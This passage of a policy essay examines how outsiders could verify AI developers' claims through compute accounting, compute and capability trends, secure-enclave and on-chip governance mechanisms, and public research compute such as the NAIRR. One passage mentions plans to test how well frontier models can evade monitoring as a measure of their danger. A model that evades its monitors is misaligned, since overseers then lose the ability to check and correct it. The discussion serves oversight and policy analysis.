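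Counting hours avoids some of the trouble with FLOP, because a company can log when a chip was busy without knowing how efficiently it worked. But somebody has to decide whether an experiment counts as research on capabilities or on safety, and a company under pressure would have reason to choose the label that suited it. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. They think further auditing measures could hold the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of a company's total, the error for a company with OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 would be roughly 10^27 operations a year, enough for ten training runs of 10^26 operations each. That might be accurate enough to check a broad shift of resources, but it would not rule out a secret project.

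Anthropic has begun to publish some figures of this kind. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, alongside measures of how much AI contributes to its research and how well people oversee AI agents. The company also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside it, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. Allocation figures show how a company divides its compute, but not the total used for any one model.

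Brundage and colleagues had left open who should see such accounts. They praised researchers who published their compute voluntarily, but expected companies to weigh openness against commercial secrecy, and government laboratories to weigh it against security. Independent auditors might be allowed to see information withheld from the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a recent example of this compromise. METR, an outside evaluator, used internal information to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it described the missing material where it could. Readers could see METR's conclusions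 and roughly where the gaps were, but could not reproduce its reasoning. This is better than relying on the developer's word alone, but the public has to trust METR instead.

### What outsiders could learn from published papers

Researchers outside the companies had meanwhile built their own record. Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 milestone systems from 1952 onwards for their 2022 study. To qualify, a system had to learn from data, come with experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to be notable, for instance for having more than 1,000 citations or for its historical importance. Citations take time to accumulate, so the researchers relied on their own judgement for systems from 2020 onwards.

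When a paper gave no total, "Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" (2022) estimated it using the two methods that OpenAI had introduced, and recorded the reasoning for each estimate in a public dataset. The estimates covered only the final training run. To allow for error, the study multiplied each estimate by a random number between one half and two, and refitted the trend to a thousand random resamples of the data.

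Training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010, close to the pace of Moore's law, and about every six months from 2010 to 2022. The largest systems seemed to follow a separate trend that began in late 2015 with AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Their training compute started about a hundred times higher than that of other systems and doubled every ten months. The ten-month figure was based on only 16 systems, which the researchers had picked out by eye before choosing a statistical cut-off to match, so they were not confident that the largest systems really formed a separate group.

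Sevilla and colleagues helped to settle a disagreement about how fast compute use was growing. OpenAI had found a doubling time of 3.4 months up to 2018. In 2021 the researcher Alex Lyzhov argued that growth had since stalled, because GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had three years earlier. Sevilla and colleagues replied that both analyses drew on few systems and fitted a single line to what were probably two trends. The estimated growth rate depends so much on which systems an analyst includes that it is a weak basis for projections far into the future.

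By May 2026 the rate had hardly changed. Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of leading models was growing by a factor of four to five a year, doubling every five to six months. It said it had limited data for the period after early 2025 on closed models, whose developers do not disclose the details. The evidence is therefore weakest for the most recent part of the trend, which matters most to a regulator. If Kaplan is right that outsiders have overestimated the compute used to train Anthropic's models, some of the apparent growth may be an error.

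### Whether compute still indicates capability

Sevilla and colleagues cared about compute because they saw it as a measurable proxy for AI progress. Recent models have weakened the link between the two. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) judged that GPT-5 was the first model in its series to use less training compute than its predecessor. OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on a large body of text, and applied it to a smaller model.

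Ho and colleagues, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, tried to measure how quickly the compute needed for a given ability was falling. No single test could do this, because leading models soon score close to full marks on any test and earlier ones score close to zero. The researchers therefore combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests. They assumed that a model's score depends on the difference between its capability and the test's difficulty, and found the values that best fitted all the scores at once. This places every model on one scale. They then related capability to training compute:

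capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here ln is the natural logarithm, k is the gain in capability from extra compute, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, the researchers looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. The models within each family used the same recipe at different sizes, so differences in capability should come from compute. The average value of k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, every year.

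At that rate, an ability that takes 10^25 operations today would take about 3 × 10^23 in two years, slightly less than GPT-3 used in 2020. But the rate is very uncertain. Each Llama family contained only four models, and the central estimates from the three families were fivefold, fourfold and twentyfold reductions each year. Their margins of error range from no improvement to a fiftyfold reduction. The method also reduces a model to a single number, although the study found that Claude models did better at programming, and worse on a test involving images, than their overall capability predicted.

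The same figures suggest that compute supplied nearly half of the progress in leading models, whose capability rose by about 0.55 units a year. In the formula, better algorithms account for 0.30 of this, and four- to fivefold annual growth in compute accounts for roughly the remaining 0.25. Kaplan gives algorithms a larger role and says that they have dominated recent gains, though he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

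A single yearly rate also probably does not apply to projects of every size. Ho and colleagues assumed that it does because they lacked the data to test this. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements do little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his made-up example, a change in network design saves a tenth of the compute or less at 10^20 operations but three quarters of it at 10^25. If most improvements are like this, they help the richest developers most, and small groups will catch up more slowly than the average rate implies.

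Kaplan's upper limit of 10^26 is the strongest recent evidence that compute is a poor guide to ability, because it covers some models that were the most capable of their time. According to backslashN, who cites a clarification on Twitter, the limit applies to all of training, including post-training. However, it is a company's statement about its own models, and it does not give a total for each one. It also covers only "most" of the models, and Nesov suspects that Anthropic's largest, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, are the exceptions.

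Kaplan was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who suggested in November 2026 that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its initial training. A laboratory would not cross a limit until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models. Loss has an advantage over compute because it reflects better algorithms as well as more operations. But it does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model improves by trial and error.

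Models with similar pretraining loss can differ in capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 137 on the same index, compared with 149 for o3. These comparisons are rough, since the two companies measure loss on different text and Anthropic did not test every model under the same conditions. Kaplan also feared that a limit on loss alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, with risks of its own. Anthropic would rather judge finished models by what they can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they contribute to building their successors.

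Tests of that kind require a model, whereas a developer can calculate a training run's compute before it begins. This is a practical reason for laws to keep thresholds in FLOP even if compute is only loosely connected with ability. How loose that connection can become before a threshold is useless depends on the danger in question. backslashN thought Kaplan's disclosure was very bad news for any plan to slow AI by monitoring compute. Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. If Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, as Nesov supposes, and algorithms have since become three times as efficient, matching it would still take about 10^26 operations.

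## Security features built into AI chips

An auditor who compares a developer's reported compute with its capacity has to rely on records kept by the developer's staff. If the chips signed reports of their activity, those reports would be harder to falsify. The techniques for this existed in 2020, but Brundage and colleagues wanted them mainly so that a company could show it had protected private data and prevented theft of its models. They discuss this in "Secure Hardware for Machine Learning", section 4.1 of their report.

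### Enclaves and remote attestation

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is an isolated part of a computer where a program can run without the rest of the machine being able to read its data or change its results. For example, an iPhone with face recognition keeps its owner's face data in a physically separate enclave, so an intruder who takes over the rest of the phone should still be unable to read the data.

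Somebody at a distance also needs to know that the enclave is real and what is running in it. Remote attestation provides this evidence in four steps:

1. The chip holds a secret key that nobody outside can read. A matching public key lets anyone check the chip's signatures.
2. The hardware measures what is running. The measurement is usually a fingerprint, a short number calculated from the program's code, and any change to the code produces a different number.
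3. The chip signs the measurement with its secret key.
4. The distant party checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it expected.

If both checks succeed, the distant party can send encrypted data that only the enclave can open. Hynes, Cheng and Song (2018), in *Efficient Deep Learning on Multi-Source Private Data*, gave the example of clinics that want to train a model together on their patients' records. Each clinic can contribute its records without showing them to the other clinics, because it releases them only to an enclave running a training program it has approved. The clinics do have to trust the company that assigns a key to each processor, in this case Intel. Hynes and colleagues called that a strong assumption.

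### What a company could prove in 2020

A company could already use an enclave on an ordinary processor to give good evidence that data had stayed private, provided the approved program did not itself leak the data. It could also show that a stated program had run. Brundage and colleagues gave the example of cloud customers, who might want to know that a provider was not saving money by running a weaker model than advertised.

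Brundage and colleagues saw special promise in a guarantee that a model had never left a particular chip. With that guarantee, a developer could let outsiders run a valuable model without giving them a chance to copy it. Nobody could yet provide it, and Brundage and colleagues wrote only that security features made for AI chips "might" do so in combination with remote attestation.

Attestation is evidence about a program on a machine. It does not show whether a model is safe or fair, whether the company had a right to use the data, or what the company was doing on other computers that provided no attestation.

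The larger problem in 2020 was that enclaves were not available on chips designed solely for AI, such as Google's TPUs. Brundage and colleagues cited research demonstrations on CPUs and GPUs, both of which they counted as ordinary hardware, but none on AI-only chips. Some researchers had kept part of a calculation inside an enclave and passed the rest to a faster, less secure chip.

Each new accelerator design would need its own investment in security. That cost is spread over every chip of the same design, so the cost per chip is highest for designs that are made in small numbers and soon replaced. Many accelerator companies were also much smaller than Intel or Nvidia, and some chip layouts might need an entirely different kind of protection. The report therefore recommended that industry and academia work together to develop security features for accelerators, or at least agree on good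 practice for using existing secure hardware.

### The Myelin test

To show how much an enclave reduces performance, the report cited one measurement from Myelin, a system that Hynes and colleagues had built at Berkeley. They trained ResNet-32, a small image-recognition network, on 50,000 32-by-32-pixel images, using a single Intel processor. With Myelin, each pass through the data took 12.9 minutes, and the trained network classified 90.8 per cent of test images correctly. On the same type of processor without protection, a pass took 12.3 minutes and accuracy was 92.4 per cent.

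The loss of accuracy came from random noise that Myelin adds during training, not from the enclave. This technique, known as differential privacy, limits what anyone can later infer from the model about a single record. When Hynes and colleagues left the noise out, accuracy returned to 92.4 per cent. The 2020 report gave the two accuracy figures without mentioning the noise, so a reader could conclude that enclaves make models worse. The difference in time, about 5 per cent, is also an unreliable measure of how much the enclave slows training. Without the noise, Myelin needed 11.4 minutes per pass, less than the unprotected processor, so the two set-ups probably differed in other ways.

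The test shows that a complete training run could take place inside an enclave, on a processor already on sale, with little delay. This was useful because methods that calculate directly on encrypted data were a thousand to ten thousand times slower than normal. But the test is weak evidence about large models. It ran on one processor, so it did not measure the slowdown from protecting the traffic between chips that large training runs depend on. It also compared the enclave with an unprotected CPU. A developer who chose a CPU with an enclave over an accelerator without one would have lost far more than 5 per cent of the speed.

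### From protecting models to monitoring developers

The introduction to the report's hardware chapter also mentions that hardware could help show how an organisation uses its computing power. Later writers made this the main purpose, and some also wanted chips to enforce limits. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes four mechanisms for such a programme. It followed an August 2024 workshop with specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy.

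Meters on a chip could count its activity for compute accounting, and a secure enclave could sign a report of the totals. Software could also distinguish AI training from other work by the number of chips involved, their steady high utilisation and the pattern of traffic between them. An enclave could also run an auditor's tests on a model without revealing the model to the auditor or the tests to the developer.

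The second mechanism limits how many chips can work together. A manufacturer could sell chips in fixed groups, with fast links inside each group and only slow links outside it. Or each chip could check the cryptographic identity of its neighbours and connect to no more than a permitted number of them. Only a regulator or another trusted body could change that number.

A chip could also help prove its location. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the server uses the delay to estimate how far away the chip is. Several servers can narrow down the location. An owner gains little by slowing the replies, because a regulator can treat a chip that might be in a forbidden country as if it were there.

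The strictest proposal is offline licensing, under which a chip works at full speed only while it has a valid licence. Each licence covers a set amount of computation, after which the chip slows down or stops until the owner obtains another. The licence carries the issuer's signature, the identity number of one chip and a serial number that rises with each new licence, so the owner cannot forge it, move it to another chip or use it twice. Intel already sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its processors, though for commercial reasons.

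These proposals changed who was likely to attack the chip. In the Myelin example, the clinics chose the enclave to protect themselves from one another and from the machine's operator. A regulator has to guard against the chip's owner, who may gain a commercial or military advantage from defeating the mechanism and can keep the chip for years. Researchers have found flaws in existing enclaves, and O'Gara and colleagues concluded that nobody had designed the enclaves' physical security to withstand an untrusted operator whom no one inspects.

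How much protection a chip needs depends on its owner. O'Gara and colleagues use a scale from earlier work that runs from owners who would spend little and fear discovery, through those who would spend heavily in secret, to those who do not care whether anyone notices. Existing features might be enough for a cloud company with a reputation to protect, but chips owned by a rival state would need much stronger protection, such as enclosures that destroy the chip's keys when opened.

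### What accelerators can do now

Nvidia closed part of the gap within two years of the 2020 report. It announced the H100 on 22 March 2022, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts next-generation H100 GPUs, its most powerful chips yet* (2022). Nvidia calls the design behind the H100 the first accelerated computing platform with confidential computing, which protects data while a chip processes them. The 2020 report probably had little influence on the design, since chips take years to reach production.

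According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100's protection encrypted data moving between the CPU and GPU, but not data in the GPU's own memory or on the direct links between GPUs. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, added encryption for both, but at the time of the study no cloud company offered Blackwell chips with the protection switched on.

By June 2026, engineers had measured how much confidential computing slows AI work. For *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same jobs with and without protection on one server with eight GPUs. With well-configured software, running finished models was only 1 to 3 per cent slower with protection, but poor settings raised the slowdown to 30 or 40 per cent. Training on all eight GPUs was 10 to 13 per cent slower, entirely because of the encrypted traffic between chips.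 These tests included training models with over 40 billion parameters and were much closer to commercial practice than Myelin's. However, both engineers work for a company called Confidential.ai, and they did not test whether the protection holds against an attack or measure traffic between servers.

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes security "comparable to a typical TEE", meaning an enclave, in the company's own TPU chips from the sixth generation onwards. Google's own service checks the attestations, and inspection by outside experts was still a plan when the document appeared. In a separate review, consultants from NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days examining the system, including the TPU platform.

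Companies use these features for the purposes that Brundage and colleagues had in mind. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, for example, describes an arrangement with Google and Nvidia to run Apple's AI services in Google's data centres under Apple's privacy rules. The same features would be less helpful to an inspector of training runs, because a signed report from one chip reveals little about a run on thousands. O'Gara and colleagues left open how enclaves on many chips could report on the whole run.

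Manufacturers have made some progress towards this. Nvidia says its Rubin platform extends protection across a rack of 72 GPUs. The Blackwell B300 can protect groups of up to eight, but *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that customers could verify the CPU and the GPUs but not obtain attestation for the software that manages the links between them. This is a security gap for customers, and it also deprives an inspector who wants to know how many chips are working together of some of the most relevant evidence.

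Privacy protections can also interfere with monitoring. In their benchmark, Asad and Grunseid found that Nvidia's protected mode switches off detailed profiling of the GPU's work and restricts its finest timers, because both could leak secrets. Such measurements would help an inspector recognise a training run. A chip that protected privacy and allowed monitoring would need meters that only the enclave could read, and rules about which totals it could release.

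### Surveillance, remote control and cost

Critics of these proposals often bring up the Clipper chip, which America's National Security Agency developed in the 1990s. It encrypted telephone calls but gave government agencies a built-in way to listen if they established their authority. Concerns about privacy and technical weaknesses kept it from wide use. O'Gara and colleagues raise the example themselves, and accept that reports from AI chips could expose trade secrets or military work and that an agency collecting the reports would attract spies.

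Their main reply is that a scheme could monitor very few chips, since high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023. Reports could be limited to facts agreed in advance, and owners could see what their chips reported. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest that a chip could enforce a rule locally, without sending data elsewhere. This would reduce surveillance but give somebody else more control over the owner's hardware.

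Nvidia objects most strongly to that control. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that any built-in means of disabling a chip is a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. It compares this to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia also needs to reassure customers abroad. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches* reports that China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chips. Nvidia does accept optional monitoring software that the customer controls.

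The argument became practical in May 2025 with the Chip Security Act, an American bill. It would require chip makers to build location verification into chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, had earlier told Reuters of a plan that would also stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The Act does not require this. The Center for AI Safety, in *The Chip Security Act*, defends the bill by quoting a clause that it may not be read as requiring a kill switch. The clause answers Nvidia's complaint as far as the bill is concerned, but it does not defend offline licensing, which works by making chips slow down or stop.

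The mechanisms differ in price and in how much they would disrupt operations. Sealed enclosures would keep out technicians as well as attackers, and in a cluster of thousands of chips even rare false alarms could interrupt training. O'Gara and colleagues think that security features might add only a small percentage to the price of already expensive chips. They prefer methods that work on existing chips, because each year of delay adds to the number of unprotected chips. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that checking a chip's location from communication delays, using only software, is feasible and relatively cheap.

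The chip industry has been less encouraging in public. In March 2026 its American trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) recounts that Foster, a cosponsor, has since said Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do the tracking. Nothing was in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. In November 2026 the bill was still being considered for inclusion in the Senate's annual defence bill.

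Even a reliable location check would show only where a chip is, not who is using it or for what. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a GPU in Singapore might be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. To tell these uses apart, a regulator would need the cloud company's records or a signed report of the chip's work. Location checks could still catch smugglers. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

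## Public compute for universities and the national research cloud

A signed report from a chip can show which program ran on it, but finding out whether a model is biased or easy to misuse requires testing the model. In 2020, few people outside the large companies had enough computing power to test the largest models. In "Compute Support for Academia", section 4.3 of their report, Brundage and colleagues asked governments to pay for more computing power for academic researchers.

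### Compute for checking companies' claims

Many academics had left for company laboratories, partly because the companies had better computers. Brundage and colleagues noted wider worries about this but concentrated on how public compute could help academics check developers' claims about commercial systems. Academics are well placed to do this because they usually have no financial stake in those systems. The report listed four ways they might use the extra compute.

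Academics could build open alternatives to commercial systems. Companies still published most of their methods in 2020, but the cost of computing often stopped others from building free versions. Academics could also examine commercial models more closely. Running a local copy may reveal problems that testing over the internet misses, but some language models were already too large to run on one computer. Researchers could use AI for automated tests that adapt as they search for failures and hidden biases in AI systems. They could also repeat a company's training run to check whether it took as much compute as the company had reported.

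These uses need very different amounts of compute. Repeating a training run takes about as much as the original, while studying a finished model can take very little. The report did not estimate how much compute academics would need. It suggested that governments give researchers credits to spend on computing, use their buying power to get a lower price, or build their own machines. It did not settle how governments could buy compute at scale without depending too much on one provider, and it warned in a footnote that the money might do more good elsewhere.

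Some companies already gave academics free computing time. Brundage and colleagues did not think this was a reliable long-term solution, because such programmes grow and shrink with the company's fortunes. Accepting donated computing time also puts academics in an awkward position when they need to check the donor's claims.

### Stanford's case for a research cloud

The best-known campaign for academic compute had other aims. On 28 March 2020, a few weeks before the Brundage report appeared, Stanford HAI's directors, John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li, called for a National Research Cloud in *National AI Research Resource* (2020). They argued that federally funded research at American universities had produced the laser, gene sequencing, the internet, GPS and AI, but that university researchers now lacked the compute and data to continue. Google had used nearly $1.5 million of computing to train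 its chatbot Meena, more than most companies, let alone university departments, could spend on one project.

Etchemendy and Li wanted the cloud to offer affordable compute, secure access to large government datasets, and experts to help people use both. Researchers might use Medicare records to look for ways to improve health and cut costs, or government weather data to forecast harvests and storms. They argued that universities would train more AI engineers and the United States would keep its lead in AI. The Center for Data Innovation (2021) later supported the plan, also on grounds of innovation and competitiveness.

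Brundage and colleagues cited Etchemendy and Li as allies, and both groups wanted more compute for academics, but they would judge a research cloud differently. A cloud meant to produce discoveries can succeed even if nobody uses it to examine a commercial model. If the purpose is to check companies, researchers also need access to the companies' models and some independence from the companies. Etchemendy and Li, however, planned a "close partnership between academia, government, and industry".

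### How strong the evidence for a compute divide was

Both arguments depended on the compute divide, the gap in computing power between large companies and universities, which few people doubted existed. Heim and Anderljung (2022) noted in *Future of Compute Review*, their submission to a British government review, that every system to set a record for training compute since 2016 had come from a private laboratory. The gap also affected people who only wanted to run a model rather than train one. BLOOM, a language model that anyone could download, needed more than 350 gigabytes of memory, and one Nvidia machine with enough memory had cost over $199,000 at launch.

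It was harder to show how much the gap harmed research. *Building a National AI Research Resource* (Ho, King and colleagues, 2021), a blueprint for the research cloud that Stanford HAI commissioned from a team at Stanford Law School, has the fullest collection of evidence. It reports an estimate that training AlphaGo Zero cost more than $25 million, when the annual budget of Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute was $90 million. It also compares the $973 million that the White House announced for civilian AI research in 2020 with the $80 billion that five technology companies spent on research and development in 2018. This second comparison exaggerates the gap, because the $80 billion covers all the companies' research and development, not just AI.

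Ho and colleagues also re-examined the fifteen systems in OpenAI's *AI and compute*. Companies had developed eleven of them, including all eight from 2015 to 2018, and universities had developed four. But the list favours compute-heavy systems, so it is better evidence of who trained the largest models than of who did the best research. The blueprint acknowledged that academics were still making important contributions to problems that needed less compute.

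In *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed used a far larger sample of about 171,000 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They found that large technology companies and the fifty top-ranked universities increased their share of AI research after 2012, when deep learning took off, and crowded out lower-ranked universities. According to the blueprint, these companies and top-fifty universities published five times as many papers per AI conference each year as universities ranked between 200 and 500. Companies also worked with top-fifty universities six times as often as with those ranked between 301 and 500.

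Ahmed and Wahed attributed the change to compute partly by analysing the text of the papers, which is indirect evidence because they did not measure each university's compute. Top universities also tend to have more money, better-known staff and closer ties to companies. Deep Ganguli and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, reported in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that academia's part in the most compute-intensive projects had shrunk. Like the OpenAI list, this finding covers only the largest projects.

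The blueprint also noted a shift in where new AI PhDs went to work. In 2011 they were about as likely to go into industry as into academia, but ten years later two-thirds went into industry and less than a quarter into academia. Access to compute may be one reason, but companies also paid far higher salaries, which more computers at universities would not change.

CSET's *The Main Resource Is the Human* (2023) surveyed more than 400 AI researchers about their own work. They tended to see talent as a greater constraint than compute, and academics were not markedly more worried about compute than people in industry. The most worried researchers were often those who already used a lot of compute.

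The survey weakens the claim that compute is what universities lack most, but it doesn't show that the divide is harmless. An academic who could never afford to train a large model may have chosen a subject that doesn't need one, and would then report no shortage. The survey has less bearing on the narrower aim of checking companies' claims, because a few well-equipped groups could do much of that work even if most academics had no use for a supercomputer.

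Universities could sometimes catch up with companies without a national research cloud. After DeepMind announced its protein program AlphaFold 2 in late 2020, academics led by a group at the University of Washington developed an open competitor, RoseTTAFold. Ho and colleagues used this example to illustrate the danger of leaving science to private companies. It also suggests that academics can keep a company in check when the work needs only modest compute, as predicting protein shapes did.

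### From a letter to a task force

Stanford HAI had begun its campaign in 2019 by persuading the presidents and provosts of 22 universities to sign a letter to the President and Congress. In March 2020 Etchemendy and Li wrote that they were holding the letter back because of the pandemic, although the blueprint dates the letter's publication to that month. The National Security Commission on AI, a government advisory body chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, also endorsed the idea.

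In January 2021 Congress passed the National AI Research Resource Task Force Act as part of the annual defence authorisation law. The Act only set up a task force to plan a research cloud, called the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which would give researchers and students compute in the same place as government and other data. The White House announced the task force's members, including Li, in June 2021.

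Ho and colleagues published their blueprint four months later. They disclosed that Stanford had lobbied for the Act, that one of the four main authors had led much of that lobbying, and that HAI received money and cloud computing from Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. They said no donor had any part in the work. Publicly owned machines are cheaper by the blueprint's figures, which counts against a bias towards the cloud companies.

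The blueprint would open the NAIRR to academics who qualify to lead research projects, a group that includes most faculty members, and to students working with them. Companies would have no access. Every eligible academic would receive a basic amount of compute without competing for it, and could apply for more. Canada's national service, Compute Canada, already worked this way, and about 15 per cent of its lead researchers received more than the basic amount. This saved a lot of paperwork. In 2021 Compute Canada judged about 650 applications in five months with 80 volunteer reviewers, while the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of university computer science, needed nearly 240,000 reviews a year for its ordinary grants.

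### Renting from the cloud or building public machines

The task force also had to decide where the compute would come from. The government could rent it by giving researchers credits to spend with companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. NSF already did this on a small scale through CloudBank. Researchers applying for certain NSF grants could request cloud computing in the same application, then choose a company through a single website. CloudBank negotiated discounts and charged no overhead. Cary's CSET submission, *Recommendations for the National AI Research Resource Task Force*, proposed that the NAIRR provide compute through CloudBank.

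Alternatively, the government could pay a contractor to build a supercomputer and have a university or national laboratory run it, as the Department of Energy had done for years.

Ho and colleagues compared the two using Summit, a supercomputer that IBM had built for Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Summit contains 27,648 Nvidia V100 GPUs. Amazon rented out the same chip in servers of eight, so 3,456 servers would match that number. They used the government's tender documents to estimate Summit's cost over five years at about $192 million. That included up to $155 million for the machine, $15 million for engineering and around $15 million for maintenance, plus interest. For Amazon, they took the lowest published price and deducted 10 per cent, the discount one large university had obtained.

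The blueprint calculated Amazon's price for constant use and for use that rose and fell each working day. It also reported comparisons from universities that owned their machines:

| Machine | Cost of owning | Cost of renting from Amazon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana University's Big Red II | $10.1 million | $24.9 million (three years) | 2.5 |
| Virginia Tech's clusters, five years | $15.5 million | $136.3 million | 8.8 |
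| Summit, five years, fluctuating use | $192 million | about $540 million | 2.8 |
| Summit, five years, constant use | $192 million | about $1.44 billion | 7.5 |

Without the 10 per cent discount, constant use would have cost about $1.6 billion. Amazon would have had to cut that price by 88 per cent to match Summit. A few years earlier, Compute Canada had estimated that commercial clouds would cost four to ten times as much as its own machines, and forty times as much for long-term storage.

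A public machine costs nearly the same whether anyone uses it or not, so its advantage over renting depends on how busy it is. If Amazon's bill were strictly proportional to use, renting would be cheaper than Summit only if the machine were idle more than about 87 per cent of the time. Demand in Canada suggested that so much idle time was unlikely. About 16,000 researchers used Compute Canada, and they wanted far more computing power than it could provide.

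The ratio of 7.5 is probably too high, because the $192 million leaves out much of the cost of running a supercomputer, such as electricity and staff. Oak Ridge's computing facility asked for $225 million to operate all its systems in 2021. If Summit alone had needed that much every year, which is certainly an overestimate, five years would have cost around $1.3 billion, only a little less than renting. The blueprint mentioned Oak Ridge's budget but left it out of the comparison. Owning still looks cheaper for a busy machine, though by an uncertain margin.

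Renting had other attractions. A new supercomputer takes about two years to build once the government has chosen a contractor, and the Department of Energy had usually replaced its machines after about seven years. Cloud companies bought new chips constantly, and many AI researchers already knew how to use the companies' software. Etchemendy told the journal *Science* that building a supercomputer centre would be "a huge mistake" because it would be out of date within a few years.

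Ho and colleagues recommended that the NAIRR begin with cloud credits and that the government build a trial machine to find out whether it could make one as easy to use as the commercial services. This was sensible because the cost comparison between the two depends most on how much compute academics would use, which nobody yet knew.

### Whether the plan would strengthen the companies

The strongest opposition came from the AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two institutes that study the social effects of technology. On 1 October 2021 they urged the task force to reconsider the whole plan. Its supporters wanted to "democratize" AI research by spreading access to compute, but the two institutes argued that the money would go to the companies that had concentrated compute.

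The institutes argued that no institution independent of the large technology companies could soon provide compute on the necessary scale. Researchers also used the companies' software tools, which shaped how they did their work. They said a public programme built on those tools would bring the companies money and make the country more dependent on them, which would make them harder to regulate. The institutes cited Etchemendy's remark about supercomputer centres as evidence that the planners intended to rely on commercial clouds. They also pointed out that executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle sat on the national security commission that had endorsed the plan.

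The institutes overstated their factual case. Compute Canada ran five systems at universities, Japan had built what was then the world's fastest supercomputer, and the US Department of Energy owned two of the three fastest. But a public machine does not end dependence on large companies. Summit's GPUs came from Nvidia, and Ho and colleagues conceded that any public supercomputer would need hardware from a concentrated industry. They also accepted that the research cloud would not break up the power of technology companies and was no substitute for competition law.

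The sums involved were probably too small to change the companies' position much. A greater danger is that researchers would come to depend on the companies. If an academic rents machines from Google to examine a Google model, Google can in principle raise the price, change the terms or withdraw the service. This dependence is a bigger problem for the checking that Brundage and colleagues had in mind than for most scientific work, and it is an argument for having at least some publicly owned machines.

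AI Now and Data & Society also objected to the planners' idea of AI research. Lawyers, anthropologists, historians and community groups had done much of the work on the harms of AI, and they needed little or no compute. The institutes wanted the government to spend the money on scholarships, fellowships that would place these researchers in federal agencies, and public consultation with the people AI affects most. They added that large models reproduced prejudices from their training data and used a lot of energy.

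Ho and colleagues replied that the NAIRR would let independent academics investigate those harms. This is a fair answer for technical tests of models, but it does not help a historian or a tenants' group, and the blueprint did not claim that compute was the best way to support them.

Government data caused a separate disagreement. The institutes saw no tested solution to the privacy problems anywhere, and wanted the task force to recommend a pause until those problems were solved. They also doubted that ethical rules for users would achieve much, because a company could later use a model trained by academics for a different purpose. The blueprint proposed starting with less sensitive data, such as satellite images, and requiring an ethics statement from anyone who wanted restricted data or extra compute. For basic access, it proposed investigating complaints after the event. These measures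 would not stop a company from reusing a published model.

### Compute or money

A government could avoid part of this dispute by giving academics money and letting them choose how to spend it. Heim and Anderljung raised this possibility in August 2022, in response to the British government's call for evidence for its Future of Compute Review. They advised that the review consider how best to support academic AI research, not only whether to provide compute. Researchers might know better than a central planner whether their work needed chips, data or more staff.

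They also gave reasons to provide compute directly. University purchasing rules can make it hard for researchers to buy enough compute. A national fund could negotiate better prices than a single laboratory, and with enough demand and expertise it could save more by building its own machines. Academics might also prefer studying theoretical questions to working on large systems.

The last reason is weaker than the others. If academics would rather do theory, giving them compute overrides their judgement, and a government would need its own reason to do that. Scrutiny of commercial models could be such a reason, since it benefits the public more than the researcher. The argument about prices does not require giving researchers compute either. A government could negotiate a discount and still give researchers cash, which they could spend on compute at the lower price if they wanted it. Only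 a publicly built machine has to be paid for before anyone knows how many researchers would choose it.

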